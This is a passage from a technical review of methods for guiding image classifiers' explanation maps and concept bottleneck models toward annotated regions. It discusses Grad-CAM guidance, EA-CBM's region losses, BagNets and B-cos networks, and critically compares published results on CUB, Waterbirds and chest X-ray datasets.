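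This trick doesn't always work. It fails when the penalty is on gradients of log probabilities, as in Ross and colleagues' method, because the subtraction leaves those unchanged. It also fails when each class has its own independent probability, as is usual when an image can contain several kinds of object, because changing a score then changes the prediction. But there are other ways to manipulate a map. According to *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), a model can reproduce arbitrary target maps while its class probabilities stay the same on all data points.

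A classifier can even produce good maps while classifying poorly. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) guided transformers' relevance maps toward object outlines. Without a loss to preserve the original predictions, the maps came to resemble the outlines but accuracy collapsed.

In the Waterbirds test, guidance raised accuracy on waterbirds on land, so it must have changed the classifier as well as the map. The result doesn't establish that the classifier changed as much as the map did, or that it now uses sensible features of the bird. It is also weak evidence about VOC and COCO, where training and test photographs have similar backgrounds and the gain of 23 points measures only the map.

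A recent experiment compares the two kinds of change directly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a colored patch in the corner, a background linked to the class, or a color cast over the whole image. In training, the shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. In the main test it was random. They used a ResNet-18 and a pretrained vision transformer, and compared four extra losses:

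- Invariance penalizes the share of attribution outside the object. It is close to the Energy loss, but uses absolute gradients.
- Alignment rewards similarity between the map and the object's outline.
- Sufficiency trains the network to classify the object with everything else masked out.
- Uncertainty trains it to give every class the same probability when the object is covered.

Invariance and Alignment, which act on the map, raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency, which changes the training images and does not use the map, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and improved the maps less. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each loss weight by the accuracy it gave on the test images with random shortcuts.

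They also showed the networks the object alone and the shortcut alone. Sufficiency produced the clearest shift from the shortcut to the object when the shortcut was a patch or a strongly correlated background. It helped less with the color cast, which also tints the object and so remains after masking.

Dembinsky and colleagues guided plain input gradients, and other gradient-based maps improved along with them. Maps made by hiding parts of the image improved less, and less consistently. If the network had stopped using the background, hiding it should have mattered less too. In one case, combining all four losses improved accuracy, the maps and the network's reliance on the object, but the maps became worse at predicting which pixels would change the network's output, apparently because the maps' focus had shifted toward the object more than the network's reliance had.

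These were small synthetic images, and input gradients are a difficult target, so guiding Grad-CAM at the final layer might work better. But earlier medical results are also mixed. For *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) made two X-ray tasks in which disease coincided with the hospital or with the camera view in most training images. They reversed this relation in the test images. The table gives the AUC for the diagnosis and the IoU between the input-gradient map and the relevant region.

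| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff trains the network to produce similar internal values for the original image and a copy with everything outside the relevant region shuffled. GradMask penalizes gradients outside that region. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the best AUC but a slightly worse map than ordinary training, while GradMask had the best map but an AUC no better than guessing. On the heart task, both methods clearly improved the map, but their gains in AUC were no larger than the variation between runs. Viviano and colleagues note that a mask can't remove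 a misleading feature inside the relevant region.

Guidance can, however, change more than the explanation map. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small gate inside a ResNet-50 to open on the bird and close elsewhere. The class prediction used the gated features, and the loss did not include Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's score for locating the bird on CUB still rose from 0.584 to 0.715, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. Training a class map directly raised the score to 0.769 but lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points.

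Most of this gain came from changes to the network's features. When Liang and colleagues froze the features and trained only the gate and the class predictor, the score reached just 0.597. When they trained the gate but let the classifier bypass it, the score was still 0.683. Training with boxes from the wrong images gave 0.619, so some of the benefit may come from learning that birds tend to be near the center. The study makes it unlikely that better maps are always a superficial effect of training on them, but changed features don't prove that the prediction depends less on the background.

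### When the background is legitimate evidence

Guidance often lowers accuracy on ordinary test images. A person in a photograph makes a bicycle more likely, so a classifier that ignores the person loses useful information. Rao and colleagues found an overall trade-off between localization and accuracy, although some guided models improved on both. The best X-DNN example gained 7.2 points in pointing-game energy and 1.4 in F1.

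Whether context should count depends on where people will use the classifier. Reeds are useful evidence for a red-winged blackbird if every future photograph comes from the same marsh, but risky if the model must also identify the bird at a garden feeder. A lower score on the original test set can therefore be a good sign, because using the reeds as a shortcut raises accuracy on that set.

A drop in performance can also mean that the method did damage. In the pneumonia task without the misleading link to the camera view, Viviano and colleagues got an AUC of 0.76 with ordinary training, 0.75 each with GradMask and RRR, 0.60 with ActDiff, and 0.50 with training on shuffled surroundings. A network trained only on altered images may also do badly because normal images differ from its training data, so the whole drop can't be attributed to lost context.

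Sometimes a developer wants explanations based on the object even where context is reliable, for example to help people learn what a species looks like. Guidance may then be worth some loss of accuracy. But a box around the whole bird won't determine which part of the bird the classifier uses, since the classifier could still use the head for every concept. Teaching a model to detect red wings by looking at the wing requires guidance for each concept.

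### Transformers and pretrained networks

Guidance can also repair large pretrained models through brief fine-tuning. Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on just 1,500 ImageNet images, three from each of 500 classes. One loss pushed relevance in the background toward 0, and another, with a much lower weight, pushed relevance on the object toward 1. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints. It fell slightly on ImageNet itself. Masks from an automatic method worked as well as human ones. Guidance based on plain input gradients was much harder to use on transformers, and the researchers had to tune it separately for each model.

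In the latest medical study, *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) guided Grad-CAM for 14 findings in chest X-rays, which changed the maps much more than the accuracy. Since one X-ray can show several findings, they compared each finding's map only with its own boxes. Their loss penalizes the share of the strongest attribution that falls outside those boxes.

| Network | Attribution inside boxes, no guidance | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | F1, no guidance → weight 1 |
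|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (convolutional) | 14.0% | 55.3% | 62.5% | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% | 43.3% | 55.1% | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% | 42.2% | 40.3% | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 9.5% | 44.6% | 57.0% | 0.683 → 0.699 |

Most of the improvement came at the lowest weight. The changes in F1 are small and come from single training runs, so they may be due to chance. Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to train and to evaluate the models, and they caution that better alignment doesn't establish that the marked regions caused the predictions. Liang and colleagues give another reason for caution with transformers. Their apparent gain on a small Swin transformer disappeared when they computed Grad-CAM without gradients through the gate, although the model's predictions didn't change.

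Better pretraining doesn't remove the need for guidance. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, identified 91.6% of birds in ordinary test photographs after fine-tuning on CUB, but only 68.4% on shifted backgrounds. Keeping the pretrained features fixed gave 89.2% on ordinary photographs and 76.6% on shifted backgrounds, so fine-tuning seems to have increased the reliance on background. Masking the background before the image entered a network gave 91.4% and 88.8%. Masking late, after the network had mixed information from different positions, gave only 74.8% on shifted backgrounds. Removing the background is therefore a serious alternative to guidance when a reliable mask is available for every new image.

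Pretrained models have also made Waterbirds a weaker benchmark. In *$A^2$* (2026), the largest DINOv2 model reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.9% on center crops, which the paper attributes to the birds' central position in the photographs. A high score on the usual version is therefore now weak evidence that guidance works. Rao and colleagues used a harder version, whose training set has no exceptions to the pairing of bird type and background, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these.

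Automatic masks reduce the manual annotation needed to guide these models. *FVG-PT* (2026), for example, uses masks from a segmentation model to keep CLIP focused on the foreground while it adapts to new classes.

### Choosing a setup

1. **Annotation.** Decide first whether context should count. If it should not, start with boxes for 1% to 10% of the images, and keep a separate region for each class. Put some annotated images in every training batch. In one of Ross and colleagues' toy tasks, this reduced the number of annotated images needed to change the network's rule from about 1,000 to 50. If the shortcut lies outside the object, add training images with the background masked out.
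2. **Layer.** Begin at the final layer, where guidance worked for every network that Rao and colleagues tested. Its coarse grid is a problem when a box is smaller than one cell, as with some lung findings. For finer maps, try an intermediate layer before the input. With B-cos networks, one such layer localized about as well as the input and made training 1.7 times as fast.
3. **Loss.** With boxes, use the Energy loss. L1 makes more sense with exact outlines, and only if the whole object should count as evidence. For a softmax classifier, penalize negative attributions outside the box as well, or use gradients of log probabilities.
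4. **Weight.** Don't choose $\lambda$ by validation accuracy if the validation images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the classification and explanation losses are about equally large, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. A small validation set without the shortcut is better still.
5. **Checks.** Train several times, and compare guided and unguided models on shifted backgrounds. Make maps with a method that training didn't use, preferably one that hides parts of the image. Then classify the object alone and the background alone, and look at each group separately. In such a test on Waterbirds, *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 84.1% from the foreground and 61.3% from the background. But the background alone gave over 90% for birds in their usual surroundings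 and 30% to 35% for the others, so the model could still classify by background when it had nothing else.

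## Training concepts on their annotated regions

A box around a blackbird can help keep a classifier from using the surrounding reeds, but the model can still compute its "red wing" score from the bird's head. An image-level label also allows this because it applies to the whole photograph, so any feature that reliably appears in the same photographs as the red wing can lower the training loss as much as the wing does. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, gives the example of a throat-color detector that uses a patch of wing because the wing predicts throat color well enough.

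Localization tests by Saralajew and colleagues showed that labeling each photograph separately weakens such links but doesn't remove them. A region annotation is an outline, box or point that marks where the red wing is in a particular photograph, which these labels don't do. Training can then penalize the model for using evidence from elsewhere in the photograph.

### One map per concept

Yan and colleagues apply region annotations directly to the concept scores in their evidence-aligned CBM, EA-CBM. A CLIP transformer divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and computes a list of 1,024 features, $F(p)$, for each patch $p$. Each concept $c$ has a filter $w_c$, which is a list of 1,024 weights, and a constant $b_c$. Together they give the evidence for the concept at each patch, and the average over all $N$ patches is the concept score:

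$$e_c(p) = w_c^\top F(p) + b_c, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p e_c(p) .$$

A linear layer then predicts the class from these scores. The map is therefore part of the computation and does not need to be estimated afterward.

Here is an invented map for "red wing" on a grid of nine patches, before adding the constant:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 (head) | −1 |
| Center | 4 (wing) | 5 (wing) | −1 |
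| Bottom | −1 | 1 (reeds) | 0 |

The nine values add up to 9, so their average is 1. Adding the constant of 1 gives a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The two wing patches contribute 9/9 = 1.00 to the average, the head contributes 0.22, and the other six patches together contribute −0.22.

If the head patch instead had the value 9 and all the others had 0, the average would still be 1 and the score still 2. A loss that depends only on the image-level label would therefore be the same for both maps.

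### Three losses on the region

EA-CBM keeps the usual concept and class losses and adds three more for images with annotated regions. At each training step, it picks one annotated concept per image, oversampling rare concepts relative to their frequency.

The first loss matches the region to the right filter. It averages the features inside the marked region into one vector $r$ and compares this vector with the filters of all concepts that have a known label in the image, using cosine similarity:

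$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(r, w_c)/\tau_m)}{\sum_d \exp(\cos(r, w_d)/\tau_m)} .$$

The loss is low when the features of the red wing resemble the "red wing" filter much more than any other filter. The temperature $\tau_m$, set to 0.12, controls how sharply the loss separates similar filters. The sum includes other concepts that are true of the same region, so "red wing" competes with "solid wing pattern" on a solid red wing.

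The second loss rewards positive evidence inside the region and penalizes it outside. It uses the map without its constant, $\tilde e_c = e_c - b_c$, and the function $\text{softplus}(u) = \log(1+e^u)$, a smooth version of $\max(0,u)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ground}} = \tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{\text{inside}}\,\text{softplus}(-\tilde e_c/\tau_g) + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{outside}}\,\text{softplus}(\tilde e_c/\tau_g)\Big].$$

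Because the two averages are separate, a small eye counts as much as the large background around it. With $\tau_g = 0.2$, the loss for the map in the table is 1.17, mostly because of the positive values at the head and the reeds. The map with all its evidence on the head has a loss of 3.86. On CUB, the training regions are squares around marked points, so they include some background, where this loss also rewards positive evidence.

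The third loss compares what happens when the marked region or another region disappears. Let $d_t$ be the fall in the score when the procedure hides the target, and $d_k$ the fall when it hides a control region:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{remove}} = \text{softplus}(\delta - (d_t - d_k)) + \tfrac12\,\text{softplus}(\delta - d_t) + \tfrac12\,\psi(d_k) .$$

The first term rewards a larger drop in score when the target region is removed than when the control region is removed. The second rewards a large drop for the target, regardless of the control. The third penalizes any change in score from removing the control, using a function $\psi$ that grows with the size of the change. Without this penalty, a model could separate the two cases by raising its score whenever a control region is removed. The margin $\delta$ is 0.25.

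If hiding the wing lowers the score by 1.5 and hiding the tail lowers it by 0.3, the loss is about 0.33 + 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.48. If each lowers the score by 0.3, the loss is 1.18.

The controls are other annotated parts of similar size, or shifted copies of the target region that stay on the object. Yan and colleagues fill each hidden area with a mixture of blurred image, column averages and noise. This loss needs up to five extra passes through the network for each concept tested, but a full training run still took between 0.3 and 4.6 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The trained model needs only the image.

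The region losses start after four epochs (passes through the training set) and increase to full strength over the next four. Yan and colleagues set the weights of these losses based on the size of their gradients relative to those of the concept loss. Halving or doubling any of these settings changed localization by at most one percentage point on the three datasets tested.

### Localization on six datasets

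Yan and colleagues compared EA-CBM with twelve other CBMs on six datasets with annotated concept regions, using the same CLIP transformer for all models. The table gives the Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS), the share of cases in which a 90-by-90-pixel window around the map's peak reaches the annotated region. The baseline scores are averages over three runs, and the other columns come from single runs.

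| Dataset | Best baseline | EA-CBM without region losses | Regions for 5% of images | Regions for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (everyday objects) | 56.0% | 39.9% | 69.2% | 83.6% |
| Pascal-Part (animals and objects) | 59.5% | 35.6% | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| MonumAI (building facades) | 64.5% | 49.2% | 78.1% | 91.3% |
| FunnyBirds (drawn birds) | 88.2% | 33.2% | 97.8% | 99.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 56.2% | 17.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
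| CelebA (faces) | 91.3% | 64.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Averaged over three runs, EA-CBM's lead over the best baseline ranged from 8.6 points on CelebA to 42.2 on CUB. Comparing EA-CBM with and without region losses isolates the effect of those losses better, because the architecture and map method stay the same. The baselines mostly need Grad-CAM at an earlier layer, whereas EA-CBM's map comes directly from its score.

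Without region losses, EA-CBM localized concepts worse than all twelve baselines on CUB, and about as well as a randomly placed peak would. Computing one map per concept therefore doesn't ground the concepts by itself, and the training objective also has to depend on the map's position.

EA-CBM's advantage was especially large on small parts. For regions that cover less than 1% of the image, its average hit rate was 83.8%, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three strong baselines. This average excludes CUB, which marks parts as points. Near misses count as hits, so the model's strongest evidence may fall inside these small parts less than 83.8% of the time.

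The region losses changed class accuracy by at most 0.3 points on five datasets. On MonumAI they raised it by 1.6 points, or about five of 321 test images. With an older CLIP network, ResNet-50, EA-CBM had the best localization on CUB, with a CTS of 76.2%, but identified only 54.3% of the birds. A linear classifier on the same network's features identified 67.1%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the region losses, but a builder who uses a different network should recheck accuracy.

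### Moving the map and changing the evidence

A high CTS could come from a change to the map alone, a known problem with guidance on class explanations. Yan and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test, in which they hid either the target or a control area of about the same size on the same object and measured how far the concept score fell.

The CUB results separate localization from evidence dependence unusually clearly. In the table, the drop ratio is the target's average extra fall divided by the average size of the change for the controls.

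| Region losses used | CTS | Target fall exceeds control fall | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% | 1.43 |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% | 1.27 |
| Removal only | 23.5% | 95.2% | 4.65 |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% | 4.87 |

Matching and grounding moved the maps' peaks to the named part almost every time, but the score depended on that part no more than before. Someone who saw only the maps would have wrongly concluded that the concepts were now grounded.

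The removal loss alone made the score depend on the named part, but the map still usually peaked somewhere else. This is possible because a patch over the background can carry information about the wing.

The separation is similar on the other datasets, except CelebA. Matching and grounding raised the share in the third column by 1.0 to 4.2 points on PACO-LVIS, Pascal-Part, MonumAI and FunnyBirds, but by 14.7 points on CelebA, from 76.1% to 90.8%.

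Leaving out only the removal loss changed CTS by at most 1.1 points on any dataset, but the score then fell less when the evidence was removed. The average fall was between 0.20 and 3.26 standard deviations with the loss and between 0.10 and 0.84 without it. On CUB, the fall was 9.5 times as large with the loss. Hiding controls lowered the scores by at most 0.21 standard deviations in both versions.

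Even with all three losses, a concept's score does not depend entirely on its annotated region. On PACO-LVIS, hiding the named part lowered the score more than hiding the controls did in only 78.2% of cases. The prototype-based concept model of Colamonaco and colleagues had a higher drop ratio than EA-CBM on PACO-LVIS, Pascal-Part and MonumAI, but EA-CBM passed the case-by-case comparison more often on all six datasets. A few very large drops can raise an average ratio, so the drop ratio should be read alongside the case-by-case comparison.

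### Trained on the regions used for scoring

EA-CBM has an advantage in these tests because its training targets closely resemble what the tests measure. On CUB, it learns to place positive evidence in squares around marked body parts, and CTS measures whether its peaks lie near the same kinds of marks on new photographs. A high score shows that this training generalizes, but it is weaker evidence of grounding than the same score from a model trained without the marks.

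Most of the baselines also had less information. Of the twelve, only Colamonaco and colleagues' model trains on part masks, which it uses to cut the image into parts. EA-CBM's lead over the others therefore mainly reflects the benefit of region annotations, and is weaker evidence about whether EA-CBM uses them better than another method would.

The removal test is somewhat more independent, because at test time Yan and colleagues fill the hidden area with the average color of the rest of the image, which differs from the fill they use in training. But the model has still learned to lower its score when something covers the wing, so it may respond partly to the covering itself. Repainting the wing brown, with no visible patch, would better test whether "red wing" depends on the color.

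A model can also localize a concept well without recognizing the property correctly. On CUB, EA-CBM's mean average precision for concepts was only 32.1%, barely above the best baseline's 31.6%. This measure is higher when a model ranks images that have a concept above images that don't. The marked region is the same for a red wing and a brown wing, so the model mostly learns from it where the wing is. It still has to learn the color from the workers' noisy labels, and errors in those labels also lower the measured precision.

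Region losses also do not prevent leakage. EA-CBM identified 86.0% of the birds on CUB, far above the 37.5% reference point from the workers' labels. Graded evidence may explain part of the gap, but a patch of wing can also reveal the species, and the class loss rewards the model for including that information in the score.

### How many images need regions

Drawing regions is laborious, but EA-CBM beat the best baseline's CTS on every dataset with regions for only 5% of the training images (53 images on MonumAI and 200 on CUB). With regions for 25%, it came within 3.3 points of the fully annotated model. CUB and PACO-LVIS gained the most from further regions, at 16.7 and 14.4 points, perhaps because they have the most concepts and a random 5% of images contains few examples of the rare ones.

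Yan and colleagues also removed the concept labels from the other 95% of images, leaving only class labels. CTS was still between 67.9% and 99.8%, and class accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated model's. The mean average precision of the concept scores fell further, from 81.5% to 47.2% on MonumAI and from 32.0% to 23.0% on CUB. With a limited budget, it therefore makes sense to collect concept labels for many images and region annotations for a smaller subset.

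Ramachandram tested even smaller budgets on CUB. The model has one attention map for each of 12 body parts, and each part concept uses only its own part's map. A loss pulls the center of each map toward the marked point. The table gives averages over three runs. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases in which the map's highest value lies within one patch of the marked point.

| Training images with marked parts | Pointing accuracy | Species accuracy |
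|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

With the first 27 images, the model reached about three quarters of its final pointing accuracy. CUB has up to 15 marked points per bird, so these images required at most 405 points, and the same points served 293 concepts. Marking parts takes much less work than drawing a region for every concept, provided that each concept belongs to a known part and the parts are in fairly predictable positions.

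These figures are not comparable with CTS because one patch is about 3% of the image's width, whereas the CTS window extends 20% of the width on each side of the peak. Pointing accuracy also measures only where the attention lies, and the EA-CBM results show that this can reveal little about evidence dependence.

Ramachandram also tried to replace the human marks with parts found by clustering image features. The best pointing accuracy was only 21.4%. Some clusters appeared consistently across images but corresponded to branches or fences.

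### Boxes from a detector

Object detectors can supply regions for named concepts without anyone drawing them by hand. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) use Grounding DINO for this, but mainly to decide which concept labels an image gets. They search each image only for concepts that a language model has proposed for the image's class. They also crop some training images to one of the boxes and keep only that box's concept as the label. No loss compares the concept's evidence with the box. Their main measurement is class accuracy when each class may use only a few concepts.

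Boxes used this way don't seem to localize the concepts well. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, VLG-CBM had the lowest CTS of the twelve baselines on CUB (22.4%), PACO-LVIS, MonumAI and CelebA. Crops may teach the model to recognize a wing on its own, but they don't prevent it from using the head when the whole bird is visible.

A saliency loss uses the boxes more directly. For each concept, it compares the attribution inside the detector's boxes with the attribution outside:

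$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}} = \max(0,\ \text{outside} - \text{inside} + 0.5) .$$

The loss is zero once the attribution inside the box exceeds the attribution outside it by 0.5. A small trial on CUB measured the ratio of average attribution inside the boxes to average attribution outside them. Fine-tuning the single concept "black head" raised the ratio from 1.25 to 1.60 without affecting class accuracy. Fine-tuning all concepts raised it only from 1.22 to 1.26, and accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.3%. The detector supplied the boxes for both training and scoring, so attribution that matched systematically misplaced boxes would still count as success.

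Such errors are likely for small parts. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* reports that vision-language models often fail to locate concepts that combine a part with an attribute, and produce noisy or incomplete masks. For birds, it would be safer to use the detector only to find the wing and take its color from a separate label. A person should also check a sample of the regions before training.

### Maps without region labels

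*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains spatial concept maps using only image-level concept labels and class labels. The model combines each concept's map with a summary of the whole image to produce the concept scores. An entropy loss encourages sparse maps but doesn't specify where the remaining evidence should lie.

Zhang and colleagues measured localization on RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object with outlined attributes such as horns and tails. SL-CBM's maps overlapped with the outlines slightly less than those of CSS, an earlier CLIP-based model, with an IoU of 16.2% compared with 17.1%. SL-CBM did better on a variant that divides the shared area by the highlighted area alone, scoring 44.6% compared with 39.3%. This variant doesn't penalize maps for missing parts of the outline, so the result mainly indicates that SL-CBM's maps include less irrelevant area. It only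 weakly supports the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the model localizes better overall.

SL-CBM also localized poorly in Yan and colleagues' tests, with a CTS on CUB of 24.3%, less than half that of a standard CBM trained in sequence. Yet on the same dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that correcting concepts by hand helped SL-CBM and harmed the two models they compared it with. SL-CBM also predicted concepts more accurately than those models, so its response to corrections can't be credited to better localization.

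For medical images, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose GenCBM, which finds concept regions by generating altered images:

1. An encoder converts the image into the internal code of StyleGAN, an image generator that can redraw the image from that code.
2. A concept layer predicts the concepts from the code, using only image-level labels for training.
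3. To locate a concept, the program shifts the code in the direction that raises or lowers its score, by several different amounts, and redraws the image each time.
4. It marks the pixels that change most and keeps those that change in at least five of the redrawn images.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin lesions and on chest X-rays. Its concept predictions had an average F1 of 63% on the skin images and 39% on the X-rays. Both figures matched the best of the other models, including a skin-image model trained on marked regions.

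There is much less evidence on localization. Fang and colleagues show pictures of the regions and describe them as the most accurate, but they report no localization score, even though they could have computed one from the skin dataset's region annotations. The generator also redraws whatever the concept direction controls. If a skin pattern usually appears beside a ruler in the training photographs, shifting the code may change both. GenCBM could then help a doctor notice the unwanted link, but its training would not remove it.

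## Building models whose concepts can be traced to pixels

Grad-CAM only estimates where a concept score comes from. EA-CBM's map is part of the computation, but it locates concepts in a grid of patches rather than in pixels, and a patch's features can hold information from anywhere in the photograph. Two kinds of network let a user trace a concept score exactly to the pixels. BagNets restrict each feature to a small patch of the image. B-cos networks let a feature depend on the whole image, but each layer is a weighted sum, so a program can trace the score back through the layers for any given photograph.

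### Concepts that see only a small patch

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a modified version of the standard convolutional network ResNet-50. ResNet-50 uses 3 by 3 convolutions, which combine each grid cell with its eight neighbors, so after many layers a cell depends on most of the photograph. BagNet replaces many of these with 1 by 1 convolutions, which only combine values within a cell. As a result, each cell of the last layer depends only on a square patch of the photograph, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in the three versions of BagNet.

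In a BagNet, a linear layer gives each image patch a score for every class, and the class score is the average over all patches. The map of patch scores therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the prediction. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was in the top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. BagNets are slower than the network they were adapted from, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570.

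The maps showed that BagNets often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. BagNets also ignore how patches fit together, so, as Brendel and Bethge point out, five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

Saralajew and colleagues used BagNets to measure how much the rest of the bird contributes to a concept score. The BagNet in their localization tests uses 33-pixel patches. At each grid position, it computes a separate vector for each concept and compares it with that concept's learned vector by cosine similarity. The cell in column $v$ and row $u$ (counting from 0) is centered on the pixel $(16+8v,\ 16+8u)$. If "red wing" peaks in column 10 and row 5, its score comes from the 33-pixel square around the point (96, 56).

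They trained the networks on CUB's species-level concept labels without a class loss, then fitted a linear probe to the trained networks' scores to measure how well the scores identify the species.

| What each concept can see | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 0.929 | 72% |
| 33-pixel patch | 90.4% | 0.832 | 43% |
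| 17-pixel patch | 84.0% | 0.800 | 32% |
| 9-pixel patch | 76.2% | 0.740 | 16% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Most of the class information in the ResNet-50 scores therefore seems to come from outside the small area that a concept such as "red wing" describes. Concept accuracy falls faster with still smaller patches, because a 9-pixel square can't contain a wing pattern or the shape of a bill.

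Saralajew and colleagues note that 43% is close to the 37.5% that a classifier reached from the workers' own labels. The comparison is inexact because the 37.5% comes from per-image labels, while the 43% comes from a network trained on species-level labels. When the team trained the same network on per-image labels, its scores identified only 25% of the birds. Both of the network's results are far below those of ordinary CBMs.

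Computing all concepts from one shared vector per position lowered concept accuracy from 95.8% to 82.5% with ResNet-50 and from 90.4% to 77.2% with 33-pixel patches. With the patches, species accuracy also fell by half, to 21%. The likely cause is the use of cosine similarity to score concepts. A single vector can be close to two concept vectors only if those are close to each other, so it is hard for one vector to match both the color and the pattern of a wing. Shared vectors may do less harm in models that score concepts differently. Joint training raised species accuracy but lowered concept accuracy.

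Saralajew and colleagues warn against reading the table as an exact causal breakdown. They didn't test every combination of settings, and replacing ResNet-50 with a BagNet may change more than the size of the visible patch. Some of the lost species accuracy may also have come from legitimate evidence, such as shapes too large to fit in a patch. Limiting the patch size doesn't determine which patch a concept uses. With species-level labels, the 33-pixel network still detected many wing concepts at the head.

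### Layers that unroll into a sum

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, keep the wide view and change the basic unit of the network instead. An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A B-cos unit has a weight vector $w$ of length 1 and computes

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\text{sgn}(\cos\theta) = |\cos\theta|^{B-1}\,(w^\top x),$$

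where $\theta$ is the angle between the input $x$ and the weights. When $B$ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger $B$ reduces the output when the input and the weights point in different directions.

Take a unit with weights (1, 0), the input (3, 4) and $B = 2$:

1. The length of the input is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$.
2. The cosine of the angle is 3/5 = 0.6.
3. The output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8.
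4. Written as a weighted sum, the effective weights are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8.

All of the output comes from the first input. The effective weights depend on the input, but for any particular input they are just numbers, and this makes it possible to unroll several layers. Suppose a second unit, with weights (0, 1), turns the same input into 3.2, all of it from the second input. A unit in the next layer has weights (0.6, 0.8) and receives (1.8, 3.2). Its cosine is 0.991, so its output is 0.991 × (0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 3.2) = 3.61. Of this, 1.07 traces back to the first input and 2.54 to the second. In a full network, multiplying the effective weight matrices of all layers gives one matrix for the photograph:

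$$f(x) = \tilde W_L \cdots \tilde W_2 \tilde W_1\,x = W_{1\to L}(x)\,x .$$

Each pixel's contribution to a class score is its value times its entry in this matrix, and the contributions add up to the score. Böhle and colleagues represent a pixel by six numbers, which are its red, green and blue values and 1 minus each of them. With only the usual three, a black pixel would be all zeros and could never contribute, even when the object being classified is black.

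Similar unrolling works for many ordinary networks, but people usually can't interpret the resulting weights. In a B-cos network, a unit reaches its maximum output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input. Training for high scores on the correct class therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns typical of that class. Böhle and colleagues converted several standard convolutional networks and kept similar accuracy on ImageNet, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the method to transformers. Rao and colleagues later used bounding boxes to guide such networks.

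### Splitting features into concepts

The unrolled map shows which pixels matter for a class, but not which concept they represent, such as a red patch, a wing or a bird. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply these concepts without concept labels. It learns a dictionary with many more directions than the network has features, and expresses each feature vector as a combination of a few of those directions.

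Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the SAE may use only one at a time. The encoder computes how strongly each direction matches the feature vector (2, 2), which gives 2, 2 and 2.83. It keeps the highest value and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies the third direction by 2.83 to recover (2, 2). Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary so that the rebuilt vectors stay close to the originals. Each direction is a candidate concept, and its value at a position in the image is its activation there.

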